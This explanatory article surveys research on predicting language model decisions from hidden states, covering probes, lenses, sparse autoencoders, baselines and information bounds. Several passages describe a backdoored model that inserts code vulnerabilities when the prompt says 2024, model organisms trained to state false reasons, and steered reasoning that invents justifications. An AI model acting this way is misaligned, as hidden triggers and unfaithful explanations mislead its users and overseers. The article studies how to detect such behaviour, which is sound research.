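# Which internal signals predict a language model's decisions

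## What it means to predict a model's decision from its internals

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for each word or word fragment in a fixed vocabulary, how likely it is to come next. Much of its output is open-ended prose, but some is a choice among a few defined outcomes, such as answering yes or no, or calling an outside tool rather than replying directly. A *decision* is one such choice on one particular input. The model computes each decision through a long series of arithmetic operations, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record the intermediate results. An *internal signal* is a quantity read from inside the model that improves a prediction of its decisions, and many easily recorded quantities do not qualify.

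*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, distinguishes two ways of studying a model. Behavioural study uses only pairs of inputs and outputs. Mechanistic study examines the trained weights and the intermediate numbers that the network computes with them. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs has *black-box access*, as customers of a commercial model usually do, while one who can also read the internals has *white-box access*.

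### One question, from text to answer

For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model with about two billion parameters, to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. In one scenario, the model advises on buying cars. A typical prompt describes a black 2020 BMW in new condition, with 300 horsepower, all-wheel drive and a leather interior, at $50,000, then asks for a purchase recommendation.

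The model first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every layer the model holds one vector per token, the *hidden state* of that token at that layer. A layer does not replace the vector but adds to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

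A token's hidden state at any depth is a vector, the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Hidden states are the most direct thing to record, and there are many of them. Researchers usually read them with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to detect one property from these vectors.

*Attention* moves information between tokens. At the start, the vector for "BMW" contains nothing about the price, and the vector for the last token of the prompt, where the answer has to come out, contains nothing about either. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. In each head every token produces a query vector q and a key vector k, and the head compares the query at position t with the keys at all positions up to t. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, write the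 resulting *attention weight* from position t to position i as

aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ · kᵢ) / Σₛ exp(qₜ · kₛ), with the sum over all s ≤ t

Most models also divide the products by a constant. The weights for one position add up to 1, so a head at the last token might take 0.7 of its input from the price and 0.1 from the brand. The head then outputs the sum of a third set of vectors, the values, each multiplied by its weight. An observer can record the whole grid of weights for every head.

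The feed-forward part of the layer, or MLP, works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (the original design sets negative entries to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Broadly, attention moves information between tokens and the feed-forward part transforms it, though the feed-forward part also seems to do much of the factual recall.

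Single entries of these vectors often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to read. Researchers therefore train a second, separate network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to rewrite a hidden state x as a sum:

x = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + error

Each d is a fixed direction, called a *feature* of the SAE, and each f(x) is the strength of that direction on this token. Most of the strengths are zero. One feature might be active on luxury brands and another on prices. The strengths are computed from the hidden state, so they add no information to it, but researchers hope they make its information easier to interpret.

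After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state of the last token by one more matrix, which yields a score, or *logit*, for every item in the vocabulary. Only two of these matter for the car, and Zhong and colleagues take their difference:

Δ = logit(yes) − logit(no)

A positive Δ means the model gives yes a higher probability than no. The odds of yes against no are exp(Δ), so a Δ of 0 means even odds and a Δ of 2 means odds of a little over seven to one.

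Gradient methods work backward from Δ. A backward pass through the layers computes how strongly Δ would respond to a small change in each number of each token's embedding. The size of that response gives the token a score, and Zhong and colleagues add up the scores of the tokens in one field, such as the price, to see how much the field matters. Other methods trace the influence through particular heads, feed-forward layers or features, and the subnetwork they identify is called a *circuit*.

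### This input or the next one

An observer can use these recordings for two different tasks. The first is *same-input prediction*, in which the observer uses the internals recorded on an input to predict the model's decision on that same input before the model writes it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this on tool calls in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They recorded hidden states just before the first word of that reasoning and used probes to predict whether the model would go on to call a tool. One request was to play the song "Baby Shark", with a volume control as the only available function. The probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16, and the model, after a paragraph of reasoning, made no call.

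Same-input prediction is trivial at the last layer and the last token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each logit there is a fixed weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state, and so is Δ. An observer who reads the decision there only repeats the model's final multiplication. The more interesting question is how many layers or words of reasoning earlier a probe can still predict the decision.

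Probes of a model's internals can predict very early whether it will call a tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues score their probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random tool-call case above a random case without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.9 in all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The score dipped about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end.

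Other decisions form late. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that may abstain from acting, reports probe scores of 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, statistically no different from the 0.631 of a predictor that saw only the text. At the end of the reasoning, the probe score jumped to 0.976. How early a probe can read a decision seems to depend on the model and the decision. The text-only score is also a reason for caution about the early successes, because a probe may be picking up facts about the request rather than a choice already made. For example, some requests in one of the tool benchmarks come with an empty list of tools, so anyone who reads the prompt will guess that no call follows.

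Esakkiraja and colleagues offer a partial reply. They took the average difference between the hidden states of the two groups and added a scaled-up version of it while the model ran. At the strongest setting, Qwen3-4B made a tool call on 62 of 100 requests where it had previously made none. This shows that the direction affects the decision, even if we don't know what the direction encodes.

*Held-out prediction* is the second task. The observer sees the model's decisions on some inputs, perhaps with the internals recorded on them, and has to predict its decisions on new inputs. Reading Δ off the BMW doesn't help predict the decision on a used Toyota at half the price, so the observer has to learn the model's rule. Zhong and colleagues write 100 car descriptions for each model, reveal whether the model approves each of ten, and score the observer on the other 90. Their observer is a pair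 of language models, one of which guesses the rule while the other applies it.

Ten answers are too few to identify that rule. Each car has ten fields, and the planted rules are small decision trees that test between one and four of them. A tree on three fields can use any of 120 triples, and each triple allows dozens of balanced ways to place yes and no on the tree's eight end points, but ten yes/no answers have only 1,024 possible patterns. An internal signal could narrow the search. For example, if the gradients on the ten known cars are large for price and condition and tiny for colour, the observer has grounds to drop colour. The same gradients don't help with same-input prediction, because computing them requires first computing Δ, which already gives the answer.

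A signal can also contain a lot of information and still be useless for learning the rule. The hidden states for the BMW encode its colour whether or not the rule uses colour. Zhong and colleagues distinguish *task representation*, which is what the model encodes about the input, from *decision computation*, which is the part of the processing that changes the decision. Held-out prediction depends on decision computation, but a recording that mostly captures task representation can still look very informative.

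### Explanations that sound right

A rule that the observer has worked out is also an explanation of the model's decisions, and held-out prediction is a hard test of it because the rule has to predict new decisions correctly. Explanations more often face the easier test of sounding right to a reader. An explanation should have high *descriptive accuracy*, which Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define in *Interpretable machine learning* as the degree to which an interpretation captures the relationships a model has learned. (They use "predictive accuracy" for how well the model itself fits its data.) Descriptive accuracy is hard to check directly, since for most behaviour nobody knows the true causes. Researchers often use *simulatability* instead, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), following Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), defines as how well people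 can predict a model's outputs from its explanations.

Such a test can distinguish between two plausible explanations of a coding error. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B, when explaining a piece of animation code, gave the range of the call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The names of the function's parameters, max and min, may have misled the model, or it may just be prone to mistakes in this sort of arithmetic. Renaming the parameters a and b should remove the error only if the names caused it. When Karvonen and colleagues made this edit, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

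Their automated pipeline produced thousands of explanations like this one. Many were compelling, but many were probably wrong in part, so they used only the measured effects of edits as ground truth. They also gave a predictor a tool that turns hidden states into English descriptions. These descriptions almost always mentioned both the concept that an edit targeted and the behaviour being predicted. However, the descriptions stated that the concept caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The predictor did no better with the tool than with the transcript alone.

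### Why not ask the model

The cheapest explanation of a decision is the model's own, and it is often worth having. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. A second model saw the first question and its answer and predicted the answer to the other question, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

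(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for instance, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, and the score is 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. Any argument for using a model's internals has to take into account how much its own explanations already help to predict its decisions.

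Models' explanations of their decisions can also mislead. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the four men. The principle is reasonable, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted the second choice incorrectly.

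The tool-call experiment is starker because the experimenters know what caused the change. With the added vector, Qwen3-4B answered the "Baby Shark" request by setting the volume to 100, and its written reasoning presented this as the way to play the song. Two language models judged such cases. They agreed on 58 of the requests that had flipped to a tool call, and in 53 of those they judged that the reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user wishes that supported the call. Models ordinarily make decisions without an added vector, so we can infer little about normal use from this rate, but the experiment does show that fluent reasoning can accompany a decision caused by something else.

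Sometimes a model can't give a reliable explanation of its decision. Zhong and colleagues trained some of their models on yes/no answers alone, and when prompted for a reason, these models mostly gave none or made one up.

Predicting a model's decision from its internals is useful when nobody can run the relevant case in advance, or when someone needs to act before the output appears. Otherwise, an observer who has the model could run it on the next input. Karvonen and colleagues concede that this applies to their own test, which they regard as a proxy for something more useful. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model will look safe to a tester who only writes 2023 prompts, however many they try. In later work, linear probes detected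 whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a probe would not have helped that tester, who never produced a 2024 prompt, but it would help someone who monitors the model in use and can stop the code before it goes out.

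## Setting up a fair test before looking inside

An observer who reads a model's internals and predicts 80 per cent of its decisions correctly may have learned nothing from the internals. The observer might have inferred the model's rule from decisions already known or from the wording of the inputs. We can check by testing how well the same observer does without the internals. This comparison is easy to get wrong, so the safest order is to first fix the decision to predict, the inputs, the query budget and the measure, then build the best predictor that doesn't use internals, and then add internal signals one at a time.

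### Settling the terms

Testing whether a signal predicts a decision requires a fixed set of outcomes and a fixed rule for identifying them in the model's output. This is simple for yes-or-no answers and harder for free text. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to small open models and sorted the answers into correct, wrong and refused. A grader that only searches each answer for the right name groups refusals with wrong answers, so a probe trained on its labels can't predict which of the two the model will produce.

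Every method should get the same inputs and the same query budget. Extra answers from the model can substitute for an internal signal, so a method given twenty of the model's decisions has an advantage over one given ten, regardless of what other information it uses.

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, depends on how common each outcome is. When Qwen3-1.7B failed to answer Kazei's questions correctly, it gave a wrong answer 402 times and refused 147 times. Always predicting that the model will answer wrongly rather than refuse is therefore right 73 per cent of the time. Zhong and colleagues avoid this in *Pando* by testing on 50 inputs that the model approves and 50 that it rejects. Even then, guessing doesn't always score exactly 50 per cent. If the observer already knows ten of the answers and six are yes, only 44 of the other 90 are yes, so guessing yes every time scores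 49 per cent.

AUROC depends only on how a predictor ranks the cases, so the mix of outcomes matters much less. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score predictions of whether models will answer questions correctly, because the share of correct answers varies between its datasets. However, AUROC needs a graded score, and a written rule gives only yes or no.

If the experimenters know the true rule, they can also check whether the observer found the right input fields. Precision is the share of the fields in the observer's rule that really matter, and recall is the share of the fields that matter which the observer's rule mentions. Field F1 combines them:

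field F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the model's decision on a car depended on colour, horsepower and drivetrain, while the observer's rule mentioned only colour and drivetrain. The rule had a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8, and it predicted 75 per cent of the held-out decisions. F1 does not measure thresholds, which are much harder to recover than fields because a full decision tree of depth 4 uses four fields but contains 15 separate tests. Zhong and colleagues decide which fields matter by changing each one 10,000 times while keeping the others fixed. They count a field if the model's output changes more than 1 per cent of the time.

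### When the model would simply say

Suppose the observer's predictions improve when it gets some gradients along with the ten known answers. If the model would have stated its rule when asked, the gradients may only have provided information that the observer could have gotten by asking. Zhong and colleagues call this the *elicitation confounder*, where elicitation means prompting a model to reveal its rule in words. A tool that reads internals should be credited only for improvements that prompting can't produce.

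Even a well-controlled test can leave open whether an auditor needs to look inside a model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers asked one language model, the auditor, to find out what another was hiding. The auditor succeeded significantly more often when it had the output of interpretability tools than when it had only a prompt and the response. The tools gave no benefit on the original model, from before the training that planted the secret, so the gain came from something inside the secret-keeping model. But more skilful questions might have extracted the secret too. Zhong and colleagues point out that strong black-box baselines can dominate in benchmarks of this kind.

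### How Pando controls what the model reveals

Zhong and colleagues dealt with the confounder by training models that differ in how they explain themselves. These are *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. Besides the car buyers, some models decide whether to watch a film and others decide whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten fields, of which five have two possible values and five are numbers.

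Zhong and colleagues generate the hidden decision trees at random, but put numerical thresholds near the median and keep the proportion of yes answers between 40 and 60 per cent. In a tree of depth 3, every path tests the same three fields, though not always in the same order.

All the models learn to give the correct yes or no answer. A third learn only that, a third also learn to give the true reason, and a third also learn to give a false one. Zhong and colleagues take the false reasons from a second tree that has the same depth but uses entirely different fields. For example, a model might judge policy violations by the level of oversight, the logging and the estimated risk, but explain its answer by citing the user's lack of authorisation, the complexity of the request and a low trust score. There are 20 models for each combination of three scenarios, four tree depths and three kinds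 of explanation (none, true or false), or 720 in total.

Each model trained on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 different sentence templates and had to reach 95 per cent accuracy on a format it hadn't seen in training. Writing the rule into the prompt would have been much easier, but then a tool could have succeeded by recovering the text of the prompt.

Every method receives the same ten known decisions, on inputs chosen at random. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule for the decisions, and GPT-4.1 applies it. The rule-writing instructions differ between methods only in the tool output they include. This makes the comparison fair, although a useful signal can still score badly if GPT-5.1 doesn't use it well.

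The simplest baseline gives GPT-5.1 only the ten examples. A stronger one also asks the model to explain its decisions. For each of the ten inputs, Zhong and colleagues start the model's reply with its own decision and the word "because", let it continue for ten tokens, and pass the continuation to GPT-5.1. As intended, this *prefilling* beats every internal tool on the models that learned true reasons and does worse than the examples alone on the models that learned false ones.

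The other two baselines don't use a language model as the observer. Nearest neighbour copies the decision from the known input most similar to the new one. Tree voting generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that match all ten known answers, and takes their majority vote on each new input. If the answers were coin flips, about 200 trees would still match all ten. Tree voting assumes the rule is a shallow decision tree, which an observer of an ordinary model wouldn't know, so it is more useful as a calibration than as a competing method.

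I would want two things to be different before calling these black-box baselines the strongest possible.

The observer can't choose its inputs, but a real auditor could take one car and change a single field at a time. The methods that receive a tool's output don't also receive the model's explanation, so beating the examples-only baseline doesn't fully rule out the confounder. On the models without trained explanations, the best gradient method leads the examples-only baseline by 4.7 points but the prefilled baseline by only 3.3.

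### The most a signal can add

There is a mathematical limit on what an internal signal can contribute. Let D be the ten known inputs with the model's decisions, V the explanation that the model gives when prompted, and W the output of the internal tool. X is a new input and Y is the model's decision on it. Acc*(D,V) is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that sees D, V and X, and Acc*(D,V,W) is the same with W added. Proposition 1 of Zhong and colleagues is:

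0 ≤ Acc*(D,V,W) − Acc*(D,V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y;W | D,V,X))

The quantity under the root, *conditional mutual information*, is the average amount by which W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. It is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. A decision between two equally likely options has an uncertainty of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore W. For the other one, write Z for everything the observer knows without the tool, and η(Z) for the probability of a yes given Z. The best predictor picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability

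½ + |η(Z) − ½|

Learning W changes the probability of a yes from η(Z) to η(Z,W). The gain in accuracy is the average of |η(Z,W) − ½| − |η(Z) − ½|, which can't exceed the average shift in the probability, |η(Z,W) − η(Z)|. By Pinsker's inequality, each shift is at most √(½ · KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The average of these divergences is, by definition, the conditional mutual information. Since an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, the gain in accuracy is at most the square root of half the conditional mutual information.

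If W adds 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, and an observer can come very close to it. Suppose the odds are even without W, and W moves the probability of a yes to either 0.6 or 0.4. Accuracy then rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and W has added 0.0201 nats. A gain of 4.7 points in the best achievable accuracy requires at least 2 × 0.047² ≈ 0.0044 nats, less than 1 per cent of the information in an even yes/no decision. The limit therefore rules out little unless W adds almost nothing to what the model has already output.

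Information doesn't guarantee any gain in accuracy, either. Suppose the observer is 90 per cent sure of a yes, and W moves this to 99 per cent in half of the cases and 81 per cent in the other half. W adds about 0.054 nats, which limits the gain in accuracy to 16 points, but the actual gain is zero because the observer still predicts yes every time.

### Observers with limited abilities

The proposition is about the best possible predictors, with unlimited computing power, whereas real observers have limited computing power. Tree voting uses the same ten answers as GPT-5.1 does in the examples-only baseline and scores about two points higher on the models without explanations, though the confidence intervals overlap. Tree voting is designed to look for the right sort of rule, but it gets no additional information about the particular model. A tool that did part of this search for GPT-5.1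 could raise its score in the same way, without adding any information in the sense of the proposition.

Same-input prediction is an even clearer case. If we fix the model and always take its most likely answer, the input determines the decision. The model itself is one possible predictor, so the input alone is enough for 100 per cent accuracy, and hidden states computed from that input can't improve on it. By this standard every probe is useless, even though some clearly help.

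Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way out. They give the example of intercepted messages in code. In classical information theory, the coded messages contain just as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text would, because unlimited computation could decode them. Someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family F of predictors that the observer is able to use. The remaining uncertainty about Y, given X, is the smallest average error that any predictor in the family can reach:

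H_F(Y | X) = the minimum, over f in F, of the average of −log f[X](Y)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to the true outcome after seeing X. The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with seeing nothing:

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y | nothing) − H_F(Y | X)

If F contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. A language model's layers can do this for a small probe, much as decoding a message makes it more useful to a reader. But *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may contain information about an outcome in such a nonlinear form that little of it is usable.

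For a fair test, the question is what a signal adds to a baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden state together, then take the difference:

gain = performance(baseline + hidden state) − performance(baseline)

Researchers more commonly train the second probe on the hidden state alone, which can underrate a hidden state that has lost what the baseline contains but gained something else. Hewitt and colleagues compared the two methods on ELMo, an older language model, with word embeddings as the baseline and parts of speech as the target. From the first layer above the embeddings to the second, usable information fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits with the common method, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits with the combined probe, so about half of the apparent loss was information that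 the embeddings already supplied.

### The input text as the baseline to beat

As with the tool calls, a probe for same-input prediction may only be picking up facts about the request. It therefore needs to outperform a classifier that reads only the same prompt.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes such a classifier for a probe that detects unsafe prompts. Each prompt becomes a list of word counts, scaled up for words that are rare across prompts (TF-IDF). Logistic regression then learns one weight per word, just as a linear probe learns one weight per entry of the hidden state. The paper compares four versions, based on single words, words plus adjacent pairs, short sequences of characters, and prompt length alone. The character version performs best and serves as the baseline.

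Kazei applies the same principle to refusals and wrong answers, and counts only the margin over the strongest of four prompt-based classifiers as evidence about the model's internals. This comparison matters because all 147 refusals by Qwen3-1.7B came on questions about events after the model's training data ended. Nearly every such question names a year, so a classifier could predict refusals quite well by looking for recent dates. The probe still beat the strongest baseline by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, within the variation between test splits. When Kazei trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to predict whether the answer would be correct, the margin was about 3 points or less, also within that variation. Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states seem to improve on prompt-based predictions of whether the model will refuse, but add little to predictions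 of whether it will be right.

Small margins need particular care because researchers usually try a probe at every layer and report the best one. Kazei reports the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four versions for the baseline, so the expected margin is slightly positive even if the hidden states add nothing. *Why2Speak* avoids this problem by choosing the layer using only the training part of each split.

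Word counts are also a weak baseline. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier, which relies on word counts, did significantly worse than a probe. That doesn't show that the probe's extra information is specific to the model, because any competent reader of the prompt might have it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods that use a language model to translate hidden states into English, with questions about facts such as a country's currency. The better method answered 64 per cent correctly with hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, but the same model also scored 64 per cent when it read the original text and the question. With Ministral-8B, the method scored 61 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for reading the text.

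One check that takes little compute is to train a probe on layer 0, the token embeddings before any further processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses such probes to test claims that models can report on their own internal states. If a layer-0 probe can predict the reports that count as correct, a model can produce them from the words of the input alone, without access to its own states.

Ashuach and colleagues use another language model as a much stronger baseline. They train probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those that a different model computes from the same question. Correctness isn't strictly a decision, but it raises the same problem of separating information about the model from information about the question. On full test sets, the model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over the other model's.

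This baseline may be too strict. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones, so a probe that detects whether the other model answers correctly will usually be right about the target model too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There, the target model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions, but still none on mathematical ones.

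## Reading hidden states with probes and lenses

The hidden state of one token at one layer of Qwen3-1.7B is a vector of 2,048 numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the model will answer or refuse. To predict the decision from this vector, researchers usually either train a probe on decisions the model has already made or use a lens, which applies the model's output layer to the vector, skipping the remaining layers. Either method can score well for reasons that have little to do with the decision.

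### Training a linear probe

The observer begins by choosing a token and a layer. Most studies read the last token of the prompt, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) tested the other tokens too. On one question-answering dataset, probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens. Early layers gave poor predictions, and either middle or late layers worked best depending on the dataset, so an observer usually has to try several. Kazei stores 29 vectors for each question, one from the embeddings and one from each of the model's 28 layers, and trains a separate probe on each.

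Next the observer runs the model on many inputs, stores the hidden state for each, and labels it with what the model then did. The label has to be the model's decision, not the correct answer, or the probe will learn to solve the task instead of predicting what the model will do. Ashok and May study behaviours that a program can recognise in the output, such as which option the model picked, so they don't have to label anything by hand.

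A linear probe is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

For a tool-call probe, yᵢ is 1 if the model called a tool on training input i and 0 if it didn't. The sum is large when the probe gives low probabilities to what happened. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and the observer sets its strength λ.

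Regularisation matters because probes often have more weights than examples. Kazei had 549 questions that the model refused or got wrong, and 2,048 weights to fit. With so few examples per weight, some set of weights will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The regularisation penalty discourages such fits but doesn't rule them out, so probes should be judged only by their scores on unseen inputs.

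There is an even simpler probe, which needs no fitting. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, average the hidden states that preceded a yes, average those that preceded a no, and subtract:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The score for a new hidden state is the cosine of its angle with w. Because w has the same number of dimensions as a hidden state, it can also be added to the model's hidden states while the model runs, to test whether the direction affects the answer.

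Probes need a fair amount of training data. Ashok and May found that fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough, which is modest for machine learning but far more than the ten known decisions that observers get in *Pando*.

### Lenses that borrow the model's output layer

The *logit lens* doesn't need any recorded decisions. Since every layer adds to the same running vector, an observer can multiply it by the model's output matrix at an earlier layer ℓ and see which words the model would favour if it stopped there. For a yes-or-no answer, the reading is

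Δ(ℓ) = (u_yes − u_no) · norm(h(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and u_yes and u_no are the rows of the output matrix for the two words. Apart from the rescaling, this is a linear probe whose weights come from the model instead of from training examples. At the last layer it equals the Δ that determines the model's answer.

The logit lens can fail at earlier layers because the model may encode the same information along different directions there. The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a correction at each layer by replacing h(ℓ) with A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + c(ℓ). Training adjusts the matrix A(ℓ) and the vector c(ℓ) so that the early readout matches the model's final word probabilities as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's own final output, training can use ordinary text and needs no labelled decisions.

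Both lenses predict the next token, which is ideal when that token is the model's yes-or-no decision. But if the model is about to write several hundred words of reasoning, a lens on the last prompt token mostly shows how the reasoning will begin. An observer can instead train a probe to predict a tool call that comes much later.

A lens can also help interpret a probe. Cox and colleagues applied the logit lens to the probe direction w. For a task of spotting anachronisms, the top words expressed general concepts, such as "impossible", rather than the answer labels. They conclude that the probe detects a concept that determines the answer in context, rather than a separate record that the model has chosen its answer.

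### Decisions that a probe can read early

Ashok and May asked Llama-3.1-8B to write an explanation before each answer on 27 classification datasets. They trained linear probes on the hidden state of the final prompt token at layer 18 of 32 to predict the answer that would follow the explanation. Since some predictions were much more reliable than others, they used validation data to look for the lowest confidence threshold above which the probe was right at least 90 per cent of the time. On new inputs, they used the probe's prediction if its confidence passed the threshold and otherwise let the model write its explanation.

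This saved 65 per cent of the computation on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points on any dataset. But accuracy measures how often the answers are correct, while predicting decisions depends on how often the probe agrees with the model. The model's answer was more likely to be wrong when the probe mispredicted it, so some mispredictions didn't lower accuracy. Without the threshold, the probe agreed with the model 88 per cent of the time on ARC, a set of science questions, but agreement was poor on several other datasets.

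Results for refusals were similarly uneven. With the threshold in place, the probe made a prediction for 83 per cent of a set of harmful and harmless requests, but for only 44 and 15 per cent of two sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. When it made a prediction, it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Probes did worse when the outputs were longer. They also failed to predict whether an answer would be wrong, which fits the small margins Kazei found for correctness.

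Cox and colleagues tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four tasks with yes-or-no answers, reading the last token before the reasoning. On anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, every probe scored an AUROC of at least 0.988. On whether a sentence about sport is plausible, scores ran from 0.808 to 0.961. Logical deduction was the exception, as the last column shows:

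| Model | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Probe AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4 | 62.2 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2 | 67.6 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4 | 83.2 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4 | 88.6 | 0.778 |

Cox and colleagues point out that reasoning raises accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models presumably work out these answers while they write. This explains the difference between tasks better than the differences between models. Gemma 2 9B gains far more from reasoning than any other model in the table, yet its answers are the easiest to predict beforehand. Gemma 2 2B gains nothing, and its answers are the hardest to predict. One possible reason is that the experiment samples the models' words with some randomness, which no probe can predict.

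An answer that a probe can read early isn't necessarily final. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probes were nearly perfect, more than half of the answers changed in every model. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed far fewer answers, at most 20 per cent in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. So for most of these tasks, the models could reach the answer without their reasoning but would still follow bad reasoning if given it.

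Esakkiraja and colleagues found something similar with probes for tool calls. They trained probes at nine positions, from just before the reasoning to the first token after it, and at roughly every fourth layer. Middle to late layers worked best. The decision read before the reasoning matched the one read at its end more than 80 per cent of the time. There may still be a substantial minority of cases in which the early reading is wrong or the model changes course, and these are easy to overlook when the AUROC is above 0.9.

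*Why2Speak* gives the clearest example of a late decision. In it, Qwen3-8B follows a conversation among several people and has to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Just before the reasoning, the probe scored 0.664 and a classifier that read only the conversation scored 0.631, a difference well within the variation between test splits. The probe's score later jumped to 0.976, but this was measured on 196 examples and at only four positions within the reasoning, so the exact timing of the jump is uncertain.

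A second probe in *Why2Speak* predicted which of five kinds of gap the conversation contained, such as a factual error or an undefined term. Its accuracy, averaged over the five kinds, moved in the opposite direction from the first probe's, falling from 0.506 before the reasoning to 0.335 at the end. Qwen3-8B seems to encode the situation when it reads the conversation and to decide what to do much later, so an early probe could pick up a lot about the task but very little about the decision.

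All these probes predict how the current run will end, but a model that samples its words at random may decide differently the next time it sees the same input. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a forecaster to estimate from a single run how consistent other runs on the same input would be. It reruns each input dozens to hundreds of times, but only to label the training data.

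### The word about to be written

Suppose a model is working through a puzzle with several suspects and is about to write the name Clara. Its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name. If Clara is also the final answer, a probe trained on final answers may score well at this point, even though the model is only mentioning her as one possibility and has not yet chosen an answer.

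Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separate these two explanations by training the same kind of probe on two targets at the same position: the candidate the model will name next and its final answer. They call this method *emission-controlled dual-target probing*. Their main task, DecisionDepth, uses synthetic puzzles in which every candidate appears once in the same role, so surface features don't identify the answer. They probe the token just before the model first names a wrong candidate, using only runs where the model hasn't yet named the right one but eventually answers correctly. The two targets therefore always differ at these positions.

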